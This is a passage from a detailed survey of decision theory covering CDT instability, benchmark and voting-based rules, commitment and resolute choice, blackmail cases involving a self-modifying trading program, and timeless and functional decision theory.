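Perhaps CDT was never meant to have agents act on the 5%. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, compares an agent who does so with a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one face down in front of her. She can work out the odds without looking, but it would be daft to bet on them when she can easily look. Similarly, if pressing currently looks best to you, that is readily available evidence about what you are likely to do, and so about whether you are a psychopath. Joyce holds that CDT has always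 required agents to use such evidence before acting.

Skyrms had provided a model of this process in 1990. The agent repeats two steps:

1. Work out the causal expected utility of each option from your present credences.
2. Raise your credence that you will choose the options that are better than your current average prospect, lower it for those that are worse, and adjust your credences about the world to match.

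One rule for the second step multiplies the probability of each option by its utility divided by the average utility, on a scale where the worst outcome is zero. For the button, this means adding 100 to every utility. Your initial credence of 5% that you are a psychopath implies a credence of 5.26% that you will press. Pressing scores 104.5, not pressing scores 100, and the average is 100.24. After one round, your credence that you will press is 5.26% × 104.5 / 100.24 = 5.49%. Your credence that you are a psychopath rises to 5.21%, and the value of pressing on the original scale falls from 4.5 to 4.27. Further rounds lower it towards zero. The process settles where pressing and not pressing are equally good, which is when your credence that you are a psychopath is 1 in 11, about 9.1%, and your credence that you will press is about 9.6%.

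Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, requires a rational agent to end up in such an equilibrium. One always exists if there are finitely many options and states and the updating rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the input credences make only small changes in the output. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable space to itself sends at least one point to itself. But an equilibrium is a set of credences, and the agent still has to choose an act. Arntzenius accepts that on this view decision theory evaluates your credences about your acts rather than the acts themselves, and admits that this is odd. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise suggests that in unstable cases the theory may recommend a state of indecision. By the standard set at the start, this isn't yet a decision rule, because it doesn't return an option.

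Some problems have more than one equilibrium. In Cake in Damascus, someone who starts out more than 80% confident of going to Aleppo ends up there, and someone less confident ends up in Damascus. Arntzenius adds a clause to pick the equilibrium with the highest utility. This selects Damascus, which has a utility of 9, over Aleppo, which has 6. But suppose the godmother has also put 20 in your bank account if she expected you in Aleppo, wherever you actually go. The Aleppo equilibrium is now worth 6 + 0.6 × 20 = 18 and the Damascus one 9 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. The clause now selects Aleppo, where you are less likely to find cake, because going there is good news about a payment you can no longer influence. CDT's defenders rejected EDT for this kind of reasoning.

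### Does CDT need the repair?

Joyce thinks that CDT needs no extra condition and that, at equilibrium, you may either press the button or leave it alone. You know that you will regret pressing, but before you decide, you don't know whether the regret would be justified. At equilibrium, pressing has a 1 in 11 chance of losing you 100 and a 10 in 11 chance of gaining you 10, so the expected loss and gain are equal. Adding a penalty because pressing is unratifiable would count the same consideration twice.

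Joyce defends this with another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, in which you can shoot a despot, but people with the nerve to shoot tend to have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Most people would not shoot. Joyce suspects that they are overvaluing the status quo, as people do in many experiments. If the despot is on his way to kill ten innocent people, some become less comfortable with doing nothing. This is a fair reason to distrust intuitions about the despot, but a weaker reason to distrust intuitions about the button, where anyone who presses it believes a moment later that she has almost certainly killed herself.

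Other philosophers also deny that Egan refuted CDT. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, applies Skyrms's model to unmodified CDT and finds instability fascinating but harmless. Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, defends the theory against the button case. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than acts, which makes the verdict depend on what the options are, the first thing any rule has to specify. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, opposes CDT but thinks Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem makes against it, since anyone who takes both boxes already accepts that a rational act can be terrible news.

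A later case of Ahmed's is harder to answer. Levinstein and Soares (2020) use it against Joyce's version of CDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Suppose that Death predicts your choice of city with 99% accuracy but cannot predict a coin toss, and that you can pay a fee of 1 to let the coin choose for you. Survival is worth 1,000, so the coin, which gives you an even chance of survival, is worth 500 − 1 = 499. But Death is in one city or the other, so your chances of surviving in Aleppo and in Damascus add up to 100%, and at least one city must be worth 500 or more. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin, whether or not your beliefs are in equilibrium. An agent who follows CDT picks a city and has a 1% chance of surviving, when paying the fee would have raised it to 50%.

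### Comparing options within each state

Wedgwood (2013), in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, changes what the agent maximises. Gandalf tells Frodo that we can't choose the times we live in, only what to do with the time we are given. Wedgwood infers that a rule should never compare how good one option is in a fortunate state with how good another is in an unfortunate one. It should compare options only within a state. *Benchmark theory* measures each option against a benchmark *b* for the state, which in the simplest version is the average utility of the available options there:

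Benchmark theory: maximise Σ P(K | A) × [U(A in K) − b(K)]

Benchmark theory takes its probabilities from EDT and its comparison of options within each state from CDT. In the button case, the benchmark is −50 if you are a psychopath and 5 if you are not. Pressing scores 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 5 = −47.25. Not pressing scores 0 − 5 = −5, so you don't press. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the benchmark in both states, and one-boxing is $500 below it, so you take both boxes. Benchmark theory is a complete formula, at least for two options, and it gives both of these verdicts, while EDT and CDT each give only one.

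The rule runs into a problem when there are more than two options. In one of Wedgwood's examples, you must take the left or the right box. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, it holds $100 and the right box holds $120. If she foresaw that you would take the right box, the left holds $1,000 and the right $500. With a perfect predictor, left scores −10 and right −250, so you take the left box. Suppose we add two ways of throwing away $1,000. They lower the benchmark in both states, so left scores 545 and right 625. You now take the right box, although you would never choose either of the added options.

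Rachael Briggs and Brian Hedden pointed out to Wedgwood that the theory also has to exclude dominated options. The smoking lesion shows why. Keep the earlier numbers, with smoking 1 better than abstaining in either state and the chance of cancer at 80% or 20%, and add a drug that is 5 better than abstaining if cancer is coming and 4 worse if it isn't, and let the chance of cancer given that you take it be 50%. Measured from abstaining, the benchmark is (1 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 2 if cancer is coming and (1 + 0 − 4) / 3 = −1 if it isn't. The scores are:

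Smoke: 0.8 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = −0.4  
Abstain: 0.2 × (0 − 2) + 0.8 × (0 + 1) = 0.4  
Take the drug: 0.5 × (5 − 2) + 0.5 × (−4 + 1) = 0

The formula recommends abstaining, which is worse than smoking in every state.

Wedgwood responds by excluding dominated options, and those you are virtually certain never to choose, before setting the benchmark. This excludes abstaining. But suppose that smoking is slightly worse than abstaining in one state, which has a one-in-a-million probability whichever option you choose. Smoking then no longer dominates, so abstaining is included again and the scores are practically what they were before it was excluded. Wedgwood presents the treatment of many options as unfinished.

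### Options as voters

*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs, 2010) offers a general explanation of why repairs keep failing. For each option A, the values U_A rank all the options as you would rank them after deciding on A. If we treat each ranking as a ballot cast by a possible future self, a decision rule resembles a voting rule, because it combines the ballots into one ranking.

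Wedgwood reports that Briggs used this analogy to apply Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no voting rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete, transitive ranking from any possible set of ballots.
- If every ballot puts A above B, so does the result (the Pareto principle).
- How the result ranks A against B depends only on how each ballot ranks A against B.
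- No single voter's ballot always decides the result.

The analogy shows where each theory goes wrong. In Newcomb's problem, both ballots rank two-boxing first, and EDT overrules them. In the drug case, all three ballots rank smoking above abstaining, and benchmark theory overrules them. CDT never overrules a unanimous vote. It averages the ballots, weighting each by the probability that you will make the corresponding decision. In the button case, this gives about 95% of the votes to the self who doesn't press, and she favours pressing because it poses no danger to her.

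However, Arrow's ballots only rank the options, while decision theories also assign them numbers. CDT adds these numbers up, which Arrow's third condition doesn't allow, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a satisfactory rule is impossible. Wedgwood himself responds by giving up the Pareto principle. Benchmark theory evaluates each option by how strongly the ballot cast on the supposition that you choose it favors it, and ignores how the other ballots rank it.

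Gallow borrows from voting theory in order to handle many options. For a pair of options A and B, work out how much better A is than B on the supposition that you choose A, and how much better B is than A on the supposition that you choose B. The difference between these two amounts is the strength of your reason to prefer A:

N(A, B) = [U_A(A) − U_A(B)] − [U_B(B) − U_B(A)]

With two options, this rule agrees with benchmark theory. If you don't press the button, not pressing is 10 worse than pressing, and if you do press it, pressing is 94.5 worse than not pressing, so you have a reason of strength 84.5 not to press. With more options, you list the pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest, then work down the list and strike out any that would complete a cycle with those above it.

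Suppose a predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $50 in box R if she predicted you would take P, $150 in P if she predicted Q, and $100 in Q if she predicted R. You have reasons of strength 115 to prefer P to Q, 80 to prefer Q to R, and 15 to prefer R to P. These preferences form a cycle, so the method drops the weakest reason, and you take P. The method gives the same answer whatever you initially expect to do. It recommends one of the $9 shells in Skyrms's problem, and adding a duplicate of an option doesn't change the ranking of the others.

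Gallow's theory sometimes recommends a dominated option. Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a predictor who puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects you not to point to. Her prediction is always correct if you point with your left hand and correct half the time if you point with your right, but using your right hand costs a small fee. Whatever she has predicted, pointing to the same box with your left hand would save the fee. Yet people who use their left hand get nothing, while those who use their right get $50 on average, less the fee. Gallow's theory recommends using the right hand, as most people would. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that this problem is general, since no plausible theory whose advice stays fixed while you deliberate can satisfy Savage's principle that if you would prefer A to B on learning that something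 is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should prefer A to B now.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A predictor can also make money from these rules. In Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box you buy contains the money with a probability of only 25%, so on average you lose 25 cents:

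0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

CDT recommends buying anyway. She cannot have predicted that you would buy both boxes, so at least one is full, and your credences that the first and the second box are full must add up to at least 100%. At least one box therefore has a 50% or higher chance of being full by your own credences, and its expected value under CDT is at least $1.50.

Ratifiability doesn't help, because even buying nothing is unratifiable. If you decide against both boxes, each is probably full, so you should want one. Benchmark theory and Gallow's theory do no better. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. Benchmark theory then scores each box at −0.71 and buying nothing at −1.08. On Gallow's measure, buying a box is 25 cents worse than refusing if you buy, while refusing is $1.63 worse than buying if you refuse. Both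 theories therefore recommend buying a box. A rule that minimises regret recommends against the option you would regret more, even when that option leaves you richer.

A defender of CDT may object that a rational agent would be unpredictable, but the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put in $2.03 instead of $3 and still make about half a cent per sale on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, won 61% more often than it lost. With the original $3, a buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would make at least 50 cents on average. The seller could respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expects him to toss a coin, and then once again no option is ratifiable.

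They take the idea of giving up precise credences more seriously. The buyer could keep a set of probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys nothing, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This version of the rule has to specify which distributions belong in the set, since a cautious enough selection would make him refuse nearly every bet.

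The seller can also make the loss certain. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he sees that purchase as an outsider would, with an expected loss of 25 cents. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. If he could bind himself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday, he would do that instead.

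## Acting as you would have committed to act

On Monday, the buyer knows he will buy on Tuesday and wishes he could stop himself. This suggests another informal fix, which is to do whatever you would have promised yourself to do. You then judge each option as it looked before the choice became urgent, so a formal rule based on this fix must specify how long before.

### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer

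The standard example comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Your car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver stops, and you offer a reward for a lift home, to be paid when you arrive. You never do what you believe will be worse for you, and you cannot lie convincingly. Once home, you would gain nothing by paying, so you know you won't pay. The driver can tell, and you spend the night in the desert. If the lift is worth 1,000 to you and the reward costs 100, someone who keeps promises gains 900 while you gain nothing.

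Parfit argues that you cannot escape by deciding to pay, because you can't decide to do something you know you won't do. Neither EDT nor CDT helps, because by the time you are home, paying cannot cause the lift, and you already know you got it.

In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, the useful commitment is to refuse a demand for money. A researcher can perfectly predict a share-trading program's behavior from its source code. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once planted, it activates after a day unless the program has sent her $100 million. She plants it only if she is sure that the program will pay. At that point, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so EDT and CDT both recommend paying. She predicts that a program following either theory will pay, so she plants the virus. She would not plant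 it if the program were certain to refuse, and the program would then lose nothing.

### Judging the disposition instead of the act

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always does what is best for himself, with a constrained maximiser, who will forgo an advantage to keep a fair bargain. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, states the resulting rule plainly:

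Constrained maximisation: in a Prisoner's Dilemma, keep any mutually beneficial agreement you can make; in every other situation, maximise your own utility

Here the agent maximises the expected value of having a disposition, worked out before he meets the people who will decide whether to trust him. An act is then rational if it comes from the best disposition, even when another act would pay more. Gauthier doesn't assume that people are transparent, only that they cannot always hide their intentions. Suppose the driver judges correctly with probability *q* whether you will pay. A promise-keeper gets the lift with probability *q* and gains 900 from it, while a promise-breaker gets it with probability 1 − *q* and gains 1,000. Keeping promises is the better disposition if

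900q > 1,000(1 − q)

which holds whenever *q* is above about 53%.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, shows that this rule needs a date. You share a desert island with a man who keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless you obey him. You can both read each other's intentions, so you train yourself to ignore all threats, and he stops making them. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's rule. It is rational to act on a disposition if:

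- when you acquired it, you had good reason to expect that it would make your life go better;
- you now have good reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better overall;
- you now have good reason to believe that having it is making your life go better.

The earliest version requires you to keep the coconut and die, which Gauthier once accepted. He later moved to the version about your life overall, which allows you to hand the coconut over if the disposition has turned out to be a mistake. But if ignoring threats saved your life years ago, that version still requires you to die rather than give up the coconut. Under the version about the present, you survive in every variant. However, that version also implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay, because being trustworthy stopped benefiting him when he got home.

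According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), Gauthier later used a different comparison, holding that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. The hitchhiker can then pay, since 900 is better than a night in the desert. But suppose the trading program intends to refuse and the virus arrives anyway. Refusing costs $150 million, and without the intention the program would have paid $100 million, so this test rules out refusing. The researcher only needs to know that the program would pay if the virus arrived, so she plants it.

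Parfit rejects the whole approach. In a case based on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot your children one by one unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on you. While the drug lasts, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and on Gauthier's view burning the manuscripts is rational too, because it results from an advantageous disposition. Parfit instead calls such cases "rational irrationality", meaning that it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will act irrationally. His example counts strongly against judging acts by the dispositions that produce them. It counts less against judging them by a plan, since a plan to keep the safe shut need not include burning the manuscripts.

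### Plans and the power to bind yourself

Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, which he set out in a 1990 book, evaluates plans:

Resolute choice: adopt the plan with the highest expected utility by your beliefs at that time, then carry it out even if another act later looks better

The usual alternative is *sophisticated choice*, in which you predict what you will do later and choose the best first step accordingly. A sophisticated hitchhiker predicts that he won't pay and stays in the desert, while a resolute one plans to pay, gets home, and pays. In resolute choice, the commitment dates from the moment you adopt the plan, so the rule cannot help a program that never thought about viruses until one arrived.

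Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, removes the need for an actual plan. He starts from a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses 10. No single piece changes whether she takes infinitely many, so each piece is worth taking. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and avoid the loss.

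Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's trouble is her inability to bind herself, and that her decision theory is not at fault. Meacham replies that an Eve with this power faces a different problem, with extra options, and that doing well there is no excuse for doing badly in the original. He also gives a rule under which an agent without the power acts as if she had used it:

Cohesive decision theory: follow the strategy *s* that maximises Σ ic(w if s) × iu(w)

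A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and options at the time. The sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and *ic* and *iu* are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The "if" can be causal or evidential. What the agent has learned doesn't affect which strategy counts as best, but it still affects what she does, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different credences.

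The rule improves EDT's answer in a betting case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whichever she says, EDT prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet costs $1 rather than $2. An agent following EDT therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses $7 on average over the ten games. An agent following the evidential version of Meacham's rule follows the strategy that EDT would favor before any announcement, so it backs the Yankees every time and gains $7 on average.

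Meacham's rule has a serious practical weakness. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking, but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go. Meacham admits this is counterintuitive.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, raises a more general doubt, using a case of Ahmed's called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25. The complete plans pay as follows:

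| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

You are almost certain that the predictor was right, so when the time comes you should bet that she was. But whatever she predicted, each plan that includes this bet pays $50 less than the plan with the opposite choice of boxes and the opposite bet. CDT therefore rejects the sensible bet when applied to complete plans. Schwarz replies that you never control both choices at once and should treat your later acts like another person's, so it doesn't matter which complete plan would be best if you could choose one. This is a good defence of the bet, but by the same reasoning the hitchhiker should accept his night in the desert.

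### Moving the decision back in time

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to get the benefits of commitment from CDT itself. His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will give you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She checks your intention with a brain scanner, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you cannot form the intention.

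Spohn adds the decision to the causal graph as a separate node, which stands for the beliefs and desires that produce the act. He calls the result a *reflexive* decision graph. If you decide at noon, your decision affects only whether you drink. If you decide before midnight, it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few bad hours. In problems with a single decision, his proposal amounts to this:

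Reflexive decision theory: make the decision whose effects have the highest expected utility, including effects that do not depend on the act being carried out

In Newcomb's problem, an early decision to take one box causes the predictor to fill it. Each decision then has the same expected utility as under EDT, but every arrow in the graph is causal. In the smoking lesion problem, the decision has no effect on the cancer, so Spohn's agent smokes. Spohn thus gets both one-boxing and smoking, which Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently combine.

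The difficulty is that people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes after the predictor has acted. Spohn answers that a rational person was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as you have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account. The answer in both problems depends on where the graph places the decision, but a person who has never considered a question may have made no decision about it. Spohn says he doesn't know the right rule for problems with several decisions in sequence, and he thinks nobody does.

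It is also unclear whether it is wise to commit before you know what you will face. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. If you will face one of these two problems and the predictions are perfect, committing to one box in Newcomb's problem has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of facing that problem is above about 50.03%.

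A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people reward trustworthiness every day, while demons who punish it are rare. That seems right about ordinary life. But Schwarz replied that ordinary people also care about integrity and reputation, so their choices may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Either way, a rule that appeals to an early commitment has to use the agent's early beliefs about which problems lie ahead.

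### Copies made before and after the rewrite

A program that can edit its own code doesn't have to rely on willpower. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that follows CDT and will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect). Events run in this order:

1. The program may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
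3. The program and its copy may each rewrite themselves.
4. They play.

At step 1, the program can cause its future copy to cooperate by rewriting itself to cooperate. It expects 2 if it makes the change and 1 if it doesn't, so CDT recommends the change. Suppose the program still hasn't made the change at step 3. The copy already exists, and nothing the program does will affect it, so CDT now recommends against the change, for the same reason that it recommends defecting against any exact copy. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

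The program has the same goals at both steps, but it evaluates consequences from a different moment. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT at any time *t* recommends becoming an agent that always does what would have been best, judged causally from *t*. Such an agent cooperates with copies made after *t* and defects against copies made before *t*. In general, it does well in problems of this kind that begin after *t* and badly in those that began earlier.

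An opponent can exploit this weakness. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher with the virus has the program's *original* source code. After she obtains it, but before she decides whether to plant the virus, the program can rewrite itself to always refuse to pay. She knows about this opportunity and uses the original code to predict whether the program will take it.

The rewrite would protect the program, but CDT recommends against it. Let *r* be the program's credence that she will plant the virus. Her decision depends on her simulation of the original code, which the program cannot affect, so *r* is the same whether or not it rewrites itself. The expected losses in millions of dollars are

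Rewrite and refuse: 150r  
Leave the code alone and pay: 100r

The program therefore expects the rewrite to cost it 50*r*. If it is certain that the virus is coming, it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The simulated program reasons the same way, so the researcher sees that it will pay, and then plants the virus.

An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help the program. Even before the researcher has obtained the code, the program treats any future simulation of its original version as a separate agent whose choice the rewrite cannot change. Meacham makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor examines the chooser before she is born. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes even if she can bind herself, because the prediction was made before she could do so.

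### Blackmail by good news

EDT recommends the rewrite that CDT rejects. If the program learns that it is rewriting itself, it has evidence that the simulated version does too, and therefore that the researcher won't plant the virus. This suggests a simple amendment, which is to take into account whatever your choice is evidence for.

Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail shows how that can go wrong. The trading program has invested in a company and puts the chance of a scandal there at 0.4%. A scandal would cost the program $150 million. An honest researcher, again a perfect predictor, finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse, she sends it a message asking for $100 million. The message explains this procedure but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

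Once the message arrives, paying would mean that there is no scandal and the loss is $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and the loss is $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Eells's appeal to self-knowledge doesn't help, because whatever the program knows about its own beliefs and desires, the message still rules out both paying when there is a scandal and refusing when there is none.

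The cost becomes clear when we compare the two ways of responding before any message arrives:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Message; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Would refuse | No message; loses nothing | Message; loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The chance of a scandal is the same in both rows, but the program that would pay loses an extra $99.6 million on average because it pays whenever there is no scandal.

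CDT refuses to pay. EDT also refuses if it chooses its response in advance, since at that point being a program that refuses is not evidence of a scandal. An evidential agent that commits early enough avoids all three kinds of blackmail, but it can still go wrong when the commitment itself is evidence of something bad. For example, if the inborn condition in the smoking lesion problem made people adopt a policy of smoking, an evidential agent choosing a policy would still abstain.

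### How early is early enough?

It is natural to date a commitment to when the agent first learns of the problem, but that is too late for the trading program if the virus is already in place by then. Meacham considers using the agent's first credences instead, but finds this choice arbitrary because it is hard to see why they should count for more than, say, the last ones. Even the first credences may come too late. If someone switched on a new program with the news of the virus already in its memory, then judging by its first credences it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so it would pay.

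Meacham prefers to use *ur-priors*, the credences that an agent ought to have with no evidence at all. These belong to no moment in anyone's life, so choosing them doesn't favour one date over another. Updateless decision theory, the subject of a later section, also evaluates policies from a standpoint before the evidence. But philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct ur-prior for everybody, and hardly anyone could write theirs down. For an agent who is unsure where she started, Meacham offers a formula that averages over the possibilities:

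Σ cr(ic) × [Σ ic(w if s) × u(w)]

Here *cr*(*ic*) is her present credence that *ic* was her starting point, and *u* is her present utility function, so she need not pursue aims she has since given up.

People often ask Meacham why anyone should act on beliefs they have since corrected. He replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by your current beliefs. That is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it does little to help the man on the island. If ignoring every threat was the best strategy by his ur-priors, the rule requires him to keep the coconut even though he can see the bomb.

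Soares and Fallenstein note that even a version of CDT that chooses a complete policy before taking account of its observations still pays in Retro Blackmail. It treats the researcher's simulation as causally separate from itself, although both run the same code.

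## Choosing the output of a computation: timeless decision theory

Since the trading program and the researcher's simulation cannot reach different decisions, a natural informal fix is to choose as if for every copy of yourself at once. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky sketched in 2009 and wrote up in 2010, turns this into a rule by treating a choice as the output of a computation.

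### A node for an unknown answer

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) begins with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor but haven't worked out the product, and a reliable source tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each display. The two displays will match unless a machine breaks. But in an ordinary causal graph, knowing the full starting state of both machines makes the displays independent. The chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 25%, and you should pay up to $25 for a bet that returns $100 if that happens.

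Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about arithmetic, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, since you can predict either display from the other. He doesn't claim that the answer exists somewhere and acts on the machines.

TDT treats a decision in the same way:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, including what you know about the starting state of your own decision process.
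2. Add a node for the unknown output of the computation you are now carrying out. Draw arrows from it to your act and to everything else that depends on the same computation.
3. For each option, set the node to that option, recalculate everything downstream, and leave the rest alone.
4. Compare the expected utilities and output the best option.

The 2009 sketch, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives this as a formula:

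TDT: maximise Σ P(this computation outputs a □→ o | the rest of the universe) × U(o)

The symbol □→ means "if it were that …, it would be that …", and step 3 is the method for working this out. TDT performs the same surgery on the graph as CDT, but on the node for the computation instead of the node for the physical act.

A deterministic computation has only one possible output, so all but one of the options in step 3 describe something impossible. A claim about what would follow from such an impossibility is a *logical counterfactual*. Yudkowsky accepts that TDT relies on logical counterfactuals but argues that they are harmless as long as the agent doesn't yet know which options are impossible. He objects that CDT makes agents imagine the same computation giving different outputs in different places, which they can already see is impossible.

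### One box, cooperation and chewing gum

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser is Andy, a person running as software. Experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., simulate his decision, and fill the opaque box if the simulation takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. If you set the node for his computation to "one box", the simulation also takes one box, and he gets $1,000,000. If you set it to "both", the opaque box is empty and he gets $1,000, so he takes one box.

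For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, with a 99% chance that they match. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as under EDT. He draws the arrow in this direction because changing how Andy decides would change the prediction, but not the reverse. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", since causal graphs aren't designed to represent relations between mathematical facts.

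In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, one node determines both moves. Setting that node to "cooperate" yields a payoff of 2 and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so TDT cooperates.

In the smoking lesion problem, the inborn condition has no arrow from the agent's computation, so your chance of cancer, *c*, stays the same whichever option you consider. Smoking is worth 1 − 10*c* and abstaining −10*c*, and TDT smokes. Yudkowsky prefers a version of the problem with chewing gum, because in real life smoking does cause cancer. In his version, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, which gives some protection:

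| | Chew gum | Don't chew |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

If you think you have a 50% chance of carrying the gene, chewing lowers your risk from 55% to 48.5%. EDT can still imply that you shouldn't chew, just as it implied that you shouldn't smoke.

To apply TDT here, Yudkowsky needs to explain why the gene is correlated with chewing gum. He supposes that people without it follow EDT and avoid gum, while people with it carry out a different computation and chew. The gene affects which computation a person carries out, but not what either computation outputs. If you carry out the same computation as people with the gene, then supposing that it outputs "don't chew" means supposing that all of them give up gum. They would still have the gene, and more of them would die.

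TDT thus both takes one box and smokes, as Spohn's agent does. Yudkowsky also argues that a causal decision theorist treats herself as a special case. When she watches other people play Newcomb's game, she uses their choices to predict what is in the box, but when her own turn comes she cuts that link. Suppose that the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games. If she relies on that figure, she will take both boxes and also accept a $100 side bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full:

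0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215

She will lose the $100 nearly every time. Joyce's version of CDT avoids the bet because his agent takes into account what she expects to do. A causal theorist can propose her own test, in which a force unknown to the predictor pushes her hand towards the opaque box alone. She would get nothing, as CDT predicts. But this tests what happens when something interrupts a decision to take both boxes, which is different from deciding to take one. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can settle the matter, because the theories differ only on the results of decisions that the agent doesn't make.

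### Functional decision theory and the transparent boxes

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later academic statement of the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent as computing a mathematical function and choosing that function's output. With a causal graph, the rule is:

FDT: maximise Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

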